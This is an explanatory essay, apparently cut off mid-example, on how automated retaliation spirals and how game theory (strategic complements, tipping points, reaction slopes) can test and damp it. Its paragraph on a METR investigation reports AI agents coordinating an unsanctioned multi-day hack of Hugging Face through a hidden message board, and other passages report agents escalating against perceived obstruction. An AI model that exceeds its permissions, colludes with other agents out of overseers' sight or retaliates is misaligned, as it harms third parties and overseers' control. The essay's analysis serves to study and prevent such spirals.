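# How retaliation between AI systems escalates, and how to test for it and damp it

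## What automated retaliation is and how it can turn into a spiral

In automated retaliation, software answers a hostile act with a hostile act of its own, without a person approving each response. A system that does this is an automated responder. Much automated defence doesn't retaliate. A firewall that drops suspicious traffic, for example, blocks an attack without harming the sender. In 2014 a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks on American infrastructure automatically. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) recount a suggestion that a later version might strike back with no human involvement. They worry that if several parties had such systems, an accident or false alarm could grow into a full conflict before anyone stepped in.

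In this invented case, Harrow, a payments firm, exchanges data with Tindall, a parcel carrier. One night a faulty backup job at Harrow sends 100 login requests a second to a Tindall server. Tindall's responder classifies the burst as an attack and, two seconds later, tries to knock the source offline by sending it one and a half times the traffic it received, or 150 requests a second. Harrow runs the same product with the same settings, so its responder classifies the flood as a new attack and sends back 225 requests a second. By the tenth response, twenty seconds in, the traffic has reached nearly 5,800 requests a second and customers of both firms have lost service, although neither firm intended an attack and both responders worked as configured.

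### The four parts of a retaliation rule

A retaliation rule is a policy that sets the trigger, target, size and delay of a hostile response. At Tindall, a burst of logins triggers a response two seconds later, which sends one and a half times the incoming traffic to whatever address the burst came from.

Changing any one of these parts could have changed the outcome that night. A trigger that exempted known partners would never have fired. A different target would have moved the damage elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that attackers who hide their identity may cause retaliation against unrelated third parties, which widens the conflict. If both firms had set the size of their response to half the incoming traffic, the responses would have been 50, 25, then 12.5 requests a second, falling below one by the seventh response. A two-hour delay would not have changed the growth per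 response, but an engineer would probably have found the backup job before the second response.

The figure of one and a half is the reaction slope, or how much a player raises its hostility for each unit it meets. When two responders have different slopes, whether the exchange escalates depends on the product of the two. If Tindall answers at 1.5 and Harrow at 0.5, each full round trip multiplies the traffic by 0.75 and the exchange dies away. Tindall therefore cannot tell whether its rule is safe without knowing or guessing Harrow's slope.

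A spiral of retaliation is a feedback loop, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input. Such a cycle can amplify the system's behaviour or damp it, and a spiral of retaliation amplifies hostile acts. Feedback loops can also form without hostility, as in the example of "thrashing" in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), where programs that compete for a computer's memory keep swapping data in and out. The swapping loads the processor, which slows the work that would have ended the competition. The same book warns that people may find such loops hard to predict in complex systems, since the conditions that produce them may not be obvious.

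*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a military version, which is also hypothetical. National leaders who want to look tough during negotiations write stricter defence policies directly into fleets of drones. The policies are narrow in scope but call for excessive counterattacks, so each border violation sets off a response that crosses a deeper boundary. Of the four parts, the leaders have kept the trigger narrow but set the size too high. The scenario illustrates a mechanism and is not evidence that it is likely.

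### What changes when a machine runs the rule

People followed retaliation rules long before computers, in feuds and in standing military orders. Software makes the exchange faster, which is the change writers on the subject mention most. Hammond and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms towards trading agents that act much faster than their overseers, leaving people less chance to react when something goes wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that in cyber incidents where discovery, response and counter-response all involve interacting automated systems, defenders may have less time to understand an incident before its effects spread. It says that whether automation makes security worse depends on the abilities of both sides and on how their systems fit together.

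Software is also consistent, so both testers and opponents can find out in advance what a responder will do. Copies of one system also tend to share its mistakes. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 AI agents running on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on its own models, but still less than people in the same situation. Harrow and Tindall bought the same product, so whatever made one responder misclassify a burst of traffic was also present in the other.

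Automated retaliation can happen on a larger scale than human retaliation because a rule can be copied. A security officer can pursue a handful of disputes in a night, while a rule installed on ten thousand servers can trigger on all of them. The copies also share the same threshold, so a bad threshold is wrong on every server.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that militaries which rely on AI for early warning and response may lose moments of human judgement. On 26 September 1983, for example, the Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Protocol told the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to treat the warning as a real attack. He judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. The cause turned out to be a rare technical malfunction. Hendrycks and colleagues think a nuclear counterstrike would probably have followed if he had reported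 it.

Petrov's good judgement is only one case, and people also escalate out of panic, pride or exhaustion. Hammond and colleagues allow that a sufficiently robust AI system might avoid some of those errors by taking in more information and giving calibrated estimates of its own uncertainty. A designer can also make a rule more cautious, for instance by requiring a second sensor to agree. But a fixed rule, like Petrov's protocol, doesn't cover situations that nobody foresaw when writing it. The disagreement is therefore about whether an automated system can recognise such a situation and hold back.

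### Players, payoffs, best response and equilibrium

The rest of the analysis uses terms from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player is anyone who makes such a choice. In the invented case, the players are the two firms, which decided what their responders would do, and the responders only carry out those decisions. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything that matters to that player.

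Suppose each firm can either restrict its system to blocking or let it strike back. Harrow's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Tindall blocks | Tindall strikes back |
|---|---|---|
| **Harrow blocks** | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| **Harrow strikes back** | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Tindall only blocks, Harrow's best response is also to block, since striking back risks lawsuits and losing a partner (a payoff of 10 for blocking, 8 for striking back). If Tindall strikes back, Harrow's best response is to strike back too rather than absorb repeated floods (5 for striking back, 2 for blocking). An equilibrium is a set of actions in which each is a best response to the rest. This game has two equilibria, one in which both firms block and one in which both strike back.

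An equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than they could be. Two firms each getting 5 would both prefer 10, but a firm that disarms alone drops to 2.

Game theory describes how managers choose a responder's rule better than it describes the retaliation that follows. Managers can weigh payoffs when they configure the responder, but once it is running, it sends its flood whether or not that benefits the firm. In the invented case, every response after the backup job left both firms worse off.

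### Reaction, complementarity and imitation

Aggression can spread through a group by at least three processes. People often confuse them because they look the same from the outside, with the number of aggressive players growing from a few to many.

In reaction, each response triggers the next. Harrow and Tindall are a pure case. Nobody has to gain anything from escalating. It is enough for each side's rules to be triggered by the other's output, or for one side to misread the other. In Anthropic's tests, for example, AI agents mistook interference for deliberate obstruction and escalated.

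Actions are strategic complements when one player's doing more raises the others' gain from doing more. The gain from aggression is the payoff of the aggressive action minus that of the restrained one, given what the others do. For Harrow, it is 8 minus 10, or −2, if Tindall only blocks, and 5 minus 2, or +3, if Tindall strikes back. Harrow may therefore arm itself merely because it expects Tindall to, even if neither has attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues tell an invented story with the same structure. Military leaders would prefer that every country automate less, but they hand more and more control to automated systems because they do not trust their rivals to hold back, and each side's faster system makes a slow one more dangerous to keep.

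Actions can also be strategic substitutes, meaning that when one player does more, the others gain less from doing more. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and if one will certainly not swerve, the other does best to swerve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window to prove they won't swerve. An automated responder can be the same kind of commitment, and it may make the other side back down if aggression is a strategic substitute. But if both drivers throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash. The formal test for complements or substitutes compares how much a player gains from more aggression at different levels of aggression by the others.

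Imitation is the spread of a practice because others see it work. For example, a third firm hears that Harrow's counterstrike once drove off a real intruder and buys the same product, though nobody has attacked it and its own payoffs have not changed. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2009) divides the ways new practices spread into contagion, social influence and social learning. The working paper of the same title distinguishes them by what makes a person adopt: contact with an adopter, enough adopters in the group, or enough evidence from earlier adopters that the practice is worth having. Imitation is social learning. Social influence is harder to classify, because a firm that arms once most of its neighbours have armed might be following the crowd or responding to a changed payoff.

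A recent case shows how hard it can be to tell imitation from a shared disposition. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, some agents cited "peers doing it" as a reason to carry on, and agents used exploits that others had shared, which looks like imitation. But Anderson cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so its peers' example may mostly have helped it justify what it was doing anyway.

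The fundamental problem in research on social interactions, according to Manski (2000), is that many different processes can generate the same observable outcome. In an Anthropic experiment, for example, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and no other way to coordinate, and they soon flooded it with automatic requests, 30 a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic attributes this failure to conformity, with similar agents all making the same choice. But the totals would look much the same under complementarity, if each agent had polled faster because the others' polling had made slow polling useless. Young is more hopeful and finds that each route of spread leaves its own "footprint" on the curve of adoption over time, but acknowledges in the working paper that this is no substitute for detailed data on individuals.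 Designers of automated responders have an advantage over economists because they can run the software in a test bed and change only what one responder receives from another.

The processes can also reinforce each other. Hammond and colleagues point to frequency-dependent selection, an idea from evolutionary game theory in which the success of a behaviour depends on how common it is. If aggression is a complement, each firm that copies it makes it more successful for the firms already using it, so the next observer sees better results and has more reason to copy it. If it is a substitute, copying makes it less successful, and the imitation should die down.

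### Runs and races

Many of the financial cases in discussions of escalation, such as bank runs, do not involve retaliation. Suppose a bank has enough cash to repay only 60 of its 100 depositors at once. A depositor loses nothing by waiting while few others withdraw, but once 60 have withdrawn, the bank has no cash left for the rest. Depositors who rush to withdraw are not punishing or targeting anyone. But each withdrawal increases what the others gain by withdrawing. This makes withdrawals strategic complements, so the same calculations apply to them as to firms' decisions about whether to arm. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI assistants able to search for and switch between financial products for their users could cause this kind of run.

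Races work similarly. When one agent begins to over-exploit a shared resource, others often respond by extracting more themselves, and the resource runs down faster, according to the same paper. In the 2010 flash crash, automated selling likewise set off more selling. But the parts of retaliation that involve an enemy don't apply to these cases. In a bank run, for example, there is no attack to blame on the wrong party (misattribution) and nobody to agree to a truce.

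### The order of work

Someone who must design or approve an automated responder can work through the questions in an order where each answer helps with the next. The first step is to describe both sides' responders by trigger, target, size and delay. The next is to test for complementarity, which means checking whether one firm's decision to arm gives the others more reason to do the same. If it does, the analyst looks for the tipping point, the share of aggressive players above which aggression becomes the best response for the others. These calculations assume clean signals and a known culprit, so the analyst has to add false alarms and then misattribution before anyone decides whether to automate the response at all. Real cases from cyber defence and finance can show where the reasoning fails, and tests of the agents themselves can show behaviour that no payoff table predicts. The last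 step is to choose damping measures, which are rules or devices that lower the reaction slope, raise the tipping point or stop the exchange. This comes last because the choice depends on the process at work. For example, a cap on the size of each response would have saved Harrow and Tindall, but it would not stop a third firm that had heard the product worked from buying it.

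## Testing whether one side's aggression makes aggression pay more for the other

In the invented case of Harrow and Tindall, Harrow's gain from aggression rose from −2 to +3 when Tindall struck back instead of only blocking. A rise like this makes their actions strategic complements.

Economists call this condition increasing differences. Write u(A, R) for a player's payoff when it is aggressive and the other is restrained, with its own action first. The payoffs have increasing differences if

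u(A, A) − u(R, A) > u(A, R) − u(R, R)

The left side is the gain from aggression against an aggressive opponent, and the right side is the gain against a restrained one. If the left side is smaller, the actions are strategic substitutes. A quicker test is to add a player's payoffs from the two outcomes where both sides act alike and subtract its payoffs from the two where they act differently. A positive total means the actions are strategic complements. For Harrow the total is 10 + 5 − 2 − 8 = 5, which matches the rise in its gain from aggression from −2 to +3.

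If aggression comes in degrees, the condition has to hold for each increase. For example, raising a counter-flood from 100 to 150 requests a second must benefit a system more, or hurt it less, when the other side is sending 200 than when it is sending 100.

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) introduced the terms strategic complements and strategic substitutes. It studies firms whose actions in one market change their rivals' behaviour in another. In the paper, an aggressive strategy means a lower price or a higher output. Whether it brings the firm a strategic benefit or a strategic cost depends partly on which term applies.

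### What follows if every player passes the test

A game is supermodular if every player's payoffs have increasing differences and some technical conditions hold. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024), a survey, traces the theory to Donald Topkis's work in the late 1970s. Roberts and Milgrom (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, applied it to many cases, including arms races, bank runs and the adoption of new technology.

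In a supermodular game, when one player becomes more aggressive, the other players' best responses become more aggressive or stay the same. This guarantees that the game has a most aggressive equilibrium and a least aggressive one. Starting with every player at its most aggressive and repeatedly switching each to its best response leads to the first. A cut in one player's aggression never makes another's best response more aggressive, so aggression never rises along the way, and the process stops at an equilibrium. Starting from full restraint and working upwards leads to the least aggressive equilibrium. For Harrow and Tindall, both starting points are already equilibria, so each procedure stops where it starts.

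An analyst rarely knows how firms will adjust to each other over time, but Roberts and Milgrom proved that a wide class of adaptive players end up between the two extreme equilibria. The class includes players who respond to what their rivals are doing and players who update their beliefs from evidence. If a vendor makes striking back cheaper for Harrow alone, neither Harrow nor Tindall becomes less aggressive in either extreme equilibrium.

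These results apply to the firms' choice of settings, not to the responders once they are running.

### Stag hunt, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

Three standard games show how the test works. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. Either can leave to chase a hare, and leaving counts as the aggressive action. In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both inform. The payoffs below belong to the row player, the player whose choice is under study.

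| | Both restrained | Only the other aggressive | Only oneself aggressive | Both aggressive | Gain if the other is restrained | Gain if the other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | +2 | +1 |

The stag hunt is a game of complements and chicken is a game of substitutes. The prisoner's dilemma is easier to misclassify. With these payoffs, the rival's aggression slightly reduces a player's gain from aggression, from +2 to +1, but the player still does better by being aggressive. Both players will therefore probably arm, and an observer who watches them do so one after the other may conclude that each drove the other to it, when each would have armed anyway.

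In the stag hunt, when the rival turns aggressive, the payoff of aggression falls from 2 to 1, but the payoff of restraint falls further, from 3 to 0, so aggression gains an advantage over restraint. Harrow's payoffs follow the same pattern. When Tindall strikes back too, Harrow's payoff from striking back drops from 8 to 5, while its payoff from blocking drops from 10 to 2. An insurer that finds that firms that strike back do worse each year as the practice spreads therefore can't conclude from this alone that the practice will die out. It would also need to track the firms that only block, since they may be doing worse still.

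Knowing how a player ranks the outcomes isn't always enough to find the sign. If the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma are changed to 3, 0, 4 and 2, each player still ranks attacking alone first, then mutual restraint, mutual aggression, and being the only restrained player. But the gain from attacking now rises from +1 when the other player is restrained to +2 when the other attacks, so the actions have become complements. The difference shows when each aggressive player is fined 1.5. The original gains become +0.5 and −0.5, which is chicken, where each player wants to be the only aggressor. The altered gains become −0.5 and +0.5, which is a stag hunt, where mutual restraint can last.

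Repeating the game can also change the sign. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave pairs of AI agents the prisoner's dilemma ranking of outcomes without any numbers and told them that the game would end as soon as anyone attacked. They could therefore keep playing only if both held back. If the chance to continue is worth 3 points, the original payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 become 6, 0, 5 and 1, and the effect of one side's attack on the other's gain from attacking changes from −1 to +2. The agents attacked in 65% of games, and in 42.5% when they could send each other public messages. This drop is consistent with the agents treating the actions as complements, since a believable promise of restraint would then make attacking less attractive. If they treated them as substitutes, the promise would make attacking more attractive. The evidence is weak, though, because messages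 can also reduce conflict in other ways, such as by helping agents agree on an informal rule.

### Where complementarity comes from

Of the reasons one side's aggression can encourage the other's, theorists of conflict have most studied the fear of being struck first. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, quote Thomas Schelling's example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, is a slower version. When a state does something to make itself safer, such as buying missiles, its neighbours become less safe, so they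 arm too.

Baliga and Sjöström show that an advantage to striking first does not always make the two sides' aggression complements, because it has two opposing effects. It makes restraint more dangerous against an aggressor, but it also increases the gain from attacking a restrained opponent. In their model, two players share a disputed territory and each decides whether to challenge for more. If only one challenges, the other can concede or fight. If both challenge, they fight and neither has the advantage of moving first.

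The table applies their formulas to illustrative values. Each player starts with half the territory. A share of the territory is worth its square root, so the whole is worth 1 and half is worth 0.71. The gains leave out the fixed cost of a challenge, which doesn't affect the comparison.

| Challenger's chance of winning if the other resists | Cost of a fight to each side | Gain if the other is restrained | Gain if the other challenges | Result |
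|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.40 | complements |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.00 | substitutes |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.20 | substitutes |

In the top row, a player who resists a lone challenger has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 1 but loses 0.1 by fighting, so resisting is worth 0 on average and the player might as well concede everything. Challenging alone therefore raises a player's payoff from 0.71 to 1, a gain of 0.29. Against another challenger, restraint yields 0, while challenging yields 0.40, which is an even chance of the prize minus the 0.1 lost by fighting. The actions are complements here because losing one's own half hurts more than winning the other half helps. When Baliga and Sjöström reverse that assumption, for instance because the prize is worth little unless one holds all of it, the actions become substitutes no matter how large the advantage of moving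 first is.

Their general result for evenly matched players is that actions are complements when conflict does little damage and the advantage of moving first is large, and substitutes otherwise. This result assumes that a restrained player can avoid a fight by conceding. They note that if players instead fear surprise attacks that lead automatically to conflict, actions could also be complements when conflict is very damaging. This exception probably matters for automated responders, because when software retaliates within two seconds, nobody at the firm has had a chance to concede. The prospect of a damaging conflict may therefore not prevent a spiral.

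Rewards for relative standing can have the same effect, but only if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose a customer compares two suppliers each year and may drop the weaker one. Aggression lowers a supplier's payoff by 2 but puts it ahead of a restrained rival, or level with an aggressive one. Being ahead is worth 1, being level 0 and being behind −4. Against a restrained rival, the gain from aggression is 1 − 2 = −1. Against an aggressive rival, a supplier gets −2 if it is aggressive and −4 if it is restrained, so the gain is +2. If the customer instead gave the better supplier a large prize, so that being ahead was worth 4 and being behind −1, the gain would be +2 against a restrained rival and −1 against an aggressive one, and the actions would be substitutes.

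Aggression can also become safer as more players take it up, because enforcement is spread thin. Suppose a regulator has the staff to investigate one firm a year. Aggression earns a firm 3 and an investigation costs it 4. A lone aggressor can expect to be the one under investigation, so its gain is −1. With two aggressors, each faces a one-in-two chance and an expected cost of 2, so the gain is +1. A regulator that could investigate both firms would keep the gain at −1 in either case. (Doubt about who attacked can have a similar effect, by shifting suspicion onto others.)

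### How provocation works under complements and substitutes

The sign also determines which outsiders can stir up a conflict. An earlier paper, *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012), models two players who each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. Two doves get 0 each. A hawk loses c, an amount only that player knows, and receives µ if the other is a dove. A dove who meets a hawk loses d. The gain from aggression is therefore µ − c against a dove and d − c against a hawk. The actions are complements if d is larger than µ, that is, if a dove loses more by meeting a hawk than a hawk receives for meeting a dove.

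Suppose µ is 2, d is 6, and c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Players with costs below 2, who make up 20% of possible opponents, will be hawks whatever the other player does. A player who faces a 20% chance of meeting a hawk finds aggression worthwhile at any cost up to 2.8. That makes 28% of players hawks, which raises the cutoff again, to 3.12. Baliga and Sjöström call this a hawkish cascade. A dovish cascade runs the other way, starting with players whose costs are above 6, who never attack. The two cascades meet where a third of players are hawks. With enough uncertainty about costs, the game has one equilibrium, unlike the stag hunt with known payoffs, which has two.

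Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist who knows player A's cost and can only make a public statement. The extremist, whom they call a provocateur, wants A to be hawkish and the opponent, B, to be dovish. Their real-world example of such a statement is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000, shortly before the Second Intifada.

A provocateur speaks up only when A would hold back if left alone but would fight if B seemed likely to. B knows this, so it takes the provocation as a sign that A is about to fight. B then fights unless its cost is above 6, and A, expecting this, fights too. With the numbers above, a provocation happens about 10% of the time, and the chance that both players fight rises from 11% to 18%.

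Some of the increase comes when the provocateur keeps quiet. B infers from the silence that A isn't one of the waverers, who would have been doves if left alone, and ruling them out makes B more nervous. Both players are worse off with the provocateur around, including the most hawkish versions of A. This happens even though everyone in the model knows that the provocation came from a third party.

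With substitutes, the same provocateur has no influence, because anything that made B more hawkish would make A more likely to back down, which is the opposite of what the provocateur wants. A pacifist does have influence. A peace rally in A's country convinces B that A will back down, so B becomes more hawkish and A backs down. This leaves A worse off, and Baliga and Sjöström can't say in general whether the pacifist makes conflict less likely. With complements, a pacifist has no influence, because they would send the calming message whatever A's cost was, so B would learn nothing from it.

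The model differs greatly from a firm's security desk because its two players move only once and an outsider has perfect knowledge of one of them. Still, it gives anyone approving an automated responder in a setting with complements a reason to ask whether an outsider could set off both sides with a public act that takes little effort. The provocation result still holds if there is a small chance that B sees the actions as substitutes and would back down, but it fails if that chance is large.

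### Finding the sign in a real case

Observed behaviour alone may not show whether one side's aggression gives the other more reason to be aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by Jaeger and Paserman on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. This could mean that the actions are complements for one side only, but the same pattern would appear if a government hit back out of anger or to please its voters, whether or not doing so served its security. During the Cold War, people disagreed for decades over a similar question, whether toughness would make the Soviet Union back down or become more aggressive.

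Someone judging an automated responder can often estimate the payoffs directly, and these questions should help.

- What are the four payoffs, for each player separately? The sign can differ between players. An attacker may back off when it meets resistance while the defender becomes more aggressive with every attack.
- What does restraint cost while the others are aggressive? This is the number most likely to be missing, because firms keep records of what they spend on striking back and seldom of what they lose by not doing so. It is also the number that turned Harrow's gain from negative to positive.
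- How much does moving first help, and can the side that moves second still concede? If the responder acts before anyone can decide to concede, a high cost of conflict no longer points clearly towards substitutes.
- If players care about their rank, does coming last cost more than coming first is worth?
- Do investigators, courts and abuse desks keep up when cases multiply? If ten complaints take ten times as long to handle as one, aggression gets safer as it spreads.
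- Does the gain keep rising as more players join in? Enforcement may thin out while the first few firms turn aggressive, and later on there may be nothing left worth attacking. The actions are then complements at first and substitutes afterwards, and finding the tipping point takes the whole curve.
- How wrong could the estimates be? Harrow's four payoffs gave a total of 5, so each of them would have to be off by more than 1.25, all in the unhelpful direction, to reverse the sign. A total of 0.5 would tell the analyst very little.
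- Would the plan under review change the sign? Baliga and Sjöström's 2019 model implies that a strong missile defence could turn substitutes into complements if its main effect is to make conflict much cheaper. If it mainly removes the advantage of moving first, it could do the reverse. They list cybersecurity software among such defences, so an analyst should run the test on the payoffs as they would be after the purchase.

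Mistaking complements for substitutes, or the reverse, can do serious harm because the remedies differ. If the two sides' acts of aggression are complements, reassurance tends to calm the other side. If they are substitutes, looking weak invites an attack. In 1914, trench warfare had given defenders the advantage, but many people in Germany and Britain still believed that attackers had it.

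## Finding the tipping point and the level at which escalation stops

Once an analyst knows that each player's aggression raises the others' gain from aggression, the next step is to work out how much aggression it takes to draw others in and how far the conflict then goes. The calculation differs between yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to install a product that strikes back, and decisions about quantity, such as how much traffic to send in reply.

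### The tipping point with two actions

In the stag hunt, a player gets 3 if both sides are restrained, 0 if only the other is aggressive, 2 if only it is aggressive, and 1 if both are. Let p be the chance that the other side is aggressive. Restraint then pays 3(1 − p) on average and aggression pays 2(1 − p) + p, so the gain from aggression is

2(1 − p) + p − 3(1 − p) = 2p − 1

The tipping point is where p is one half, because the gain there is zero. A player who estimates p at 40% does better to hold back, and one who estimates it at 60% does better to attack.

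In any game of complements with two equilibria, the tipping point is L / (L + G), where L is what a player loses by being aggressive towards a restrained opponent and G is what it gains by being aggressive towards an aggressive one. Harrow loses 2 by striking back if Tindall only blocks and gains 3 if Tindall strikes back too, so its tipping point is 2/5. Harrow should strike back once it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that Tindall will.

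In a large group whose members meet at random, p is the share of aggressive players. Suppose all the firms in Harrow's industry have Harrow's payoffs, and 30% of them strike back. Firms that review their settings will switch to blocking, and the share that strikes back will fall towards zero. If 50% strike back, firms that review their settings will switch to striking back until all of them do. The share could in theory stay at exactly 40%, but any small change would start it moving towards zero or 100%.

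In chicken, the gain is 1 − 2p, which is also zero at one half. But the gain is positive below one half and negative above it, so the group moves towards one half from either side. An analyst who finds a share with zero gain should check which way the sign changes before calling it a tipping point.

### When players have different thresholds

Firms rarely have identical payoffs. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99.

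The same reasoning works for ten firms with thresholds from 0 to 9. The firm with a threshold of 0 strikes back whatever the others do. That is enough for the firm with a threshold of 1 to strike back, those two are enough for the firm with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten strike back. If the firm with a threshold of 1 becomes slightly more cautious and its threshold rises to 2, the first firm still strikes back, but no other firm does, because none has a threshold of 1 or less. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

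Granovetter warns against inferring people's dispositions from what a group does. His two crowds differ by a single person's threshold, but a newspaper would probably describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as one troublemaker among solid citizens. An investigator who finds ten firms attacking each other could make the same mistake.

Let r be the share of a group that is already aggressive and F(r) the share with thresholds at or below r. The share in the next period is F(r), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. When the standard deviation is just below 12.2 percentage points, about 6% of people riot. Just above it, almost everyone does. The average threshold is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reliably predict whether a cascade will happen.

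The level at which escalation stops also depends on how many firms are already retaliating. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* contrasts Granovetter, who worked out where a group ends up if nobody has acted yet, with Schelling, who looked for every level at which it could settle. The group of ten with the gap can settle at one aggressor or at all ten. If a past dispute has already left two firms striking back, the rest will follow, and an analyst who starts the calculation from zero would miss this.

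A record of small incidents that came to nothing is also weak evidence that a large one won't happen. Granovetter imagined a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99% and random crowds of 100 gather. About 37% of the crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. More than half the crowds therefore have at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's mix exactly.

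The result can also depend on who watches whom. In another of Granovetter's examples, a person with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 of 100 people have joined a riot. If 15 of the person's 20 friends have joined and each friend counts double, the share looks like 52.5%, and the person joins. A payments firm may similarly give more weight to its main partners than to the industry as a whole.

These models assume that each player follows its threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group, and so more predictable. But over a long enough period, accidents can fill gaps that would otherwise stop a cascade. In the group of ten with the gap, if one of the two firms with a threshold of 2 struck back by accident, all the others would follow.

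### How high hostility goes when it comes in degrees

A tipping point doesn't show how hard the players will hit each other. For that, the analyst needs to treat hostility as a quantity. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, modelled arms races in this way. If x and y are two countries' levels of arms, his equations for how fast those levels change are

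dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction terms, k and l, measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The restraint terms, a and b, measure how strongly the cost of a country's own arms holds it back. The terms g and h represent grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The race settles down if ab is greater than kl. Otherwise, if both sides have grievances, arms grow without limit.

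Automated responders act in steps, so a simpler version of Richardson's model suits them better. Each side's hostility equals a base level plus its reaction slope times the hostility it receives. The exchange settles if the product of the two slopes is below 1. Richardson's model has the same condition, because a country in it stops changing its arms when x = (k/a)y + g/a, so its reaction slope is k/a.

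Suppose one side has a slope of 1.3, the other has a slope of 0.7, and both have a base level of 1. The product of the slopes is 0.91, so the exchange stops escalating. But the first side settles at (1 + 1.3) / (1 − 0.91), or about 25.6, and the second at (1 + 0.7) / (1 − 0.91), or about 18.9. Each side is then more than 18 times as hostile as it would be alone.

The final level is very sensitive to the slopes when their product is close to 1. In this table, only the second side's slope changes.

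| First side's slope | Second side's slope | Product | First side's final level | Second side's final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 25.6 | 18.9 |
| 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 92 | 70 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 1.001 | no limit | no limit |

An engineer who measures a slope as 0.7 with a margin of error of 10% therefore can't rule out a runaway exchange. Short tests can also mislead. If the sides take turns and the first side starts, that side's hostility is still below 9 after its fifth move and takes 25 moves to reach 23.

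When the product is above 1, hostility grows until something outside the rule stops it. Harrow and Tindall each had a slope of 1.5, so every round trip multiplied the traffic by 2.25. If neither firm's connection could carry more than 10,000 requests a second, they would hit that limit at the twelfth response, 24 seconds in. Each would then keep sending as much as it could until someone intervened or the equipment failed. Growth also stops when one side runs out of money or capacity, but in that case the exchange ends. Extra resources add little time, because a connection with ten times the capacity would delay the limit by only 12 seconds.

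A rule that responds to only part of what it receives can have its own tipping point. Suppose both firms keep the slope of 1.5 but subtract 60 requests a second from each response. The faulty backup job's 100 requests a second would draw responses of 90, 75, 52.5 and 18.75, and then nothing. A burst of 130 would draw 135, then 142.5, then about 154, and keep growing. The tipping point is 120, where the response equals the burst. Testing only with bursts below 120 would make this rule look safe.

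Adding a third responder can also destabilise rules that are safe in pairs. Suppose three responders each have a slope of 0.6 and answer the combined hostility of the other two. With any two alone, the product of the slopes would be 0.36, and the exchange would soon die away. But if all three start at 10, each receives 20 and sends 12, then receives 24 and sends 14.4. In a group of n identical responders that all react to one another, the slope has to be below 1/(n − 1) for exchanges to die away, so with eleven responders the limit is 0.1.

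### Two booksellers on Amazon

In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon were a clear example of a slope product above 1. Amazon let outside sellers set prices with software that took rivals' prices into account, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011). In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) wrote that someone in his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print reference work, and found two new copies on sale, the cheaper one for $1,730,045.91.

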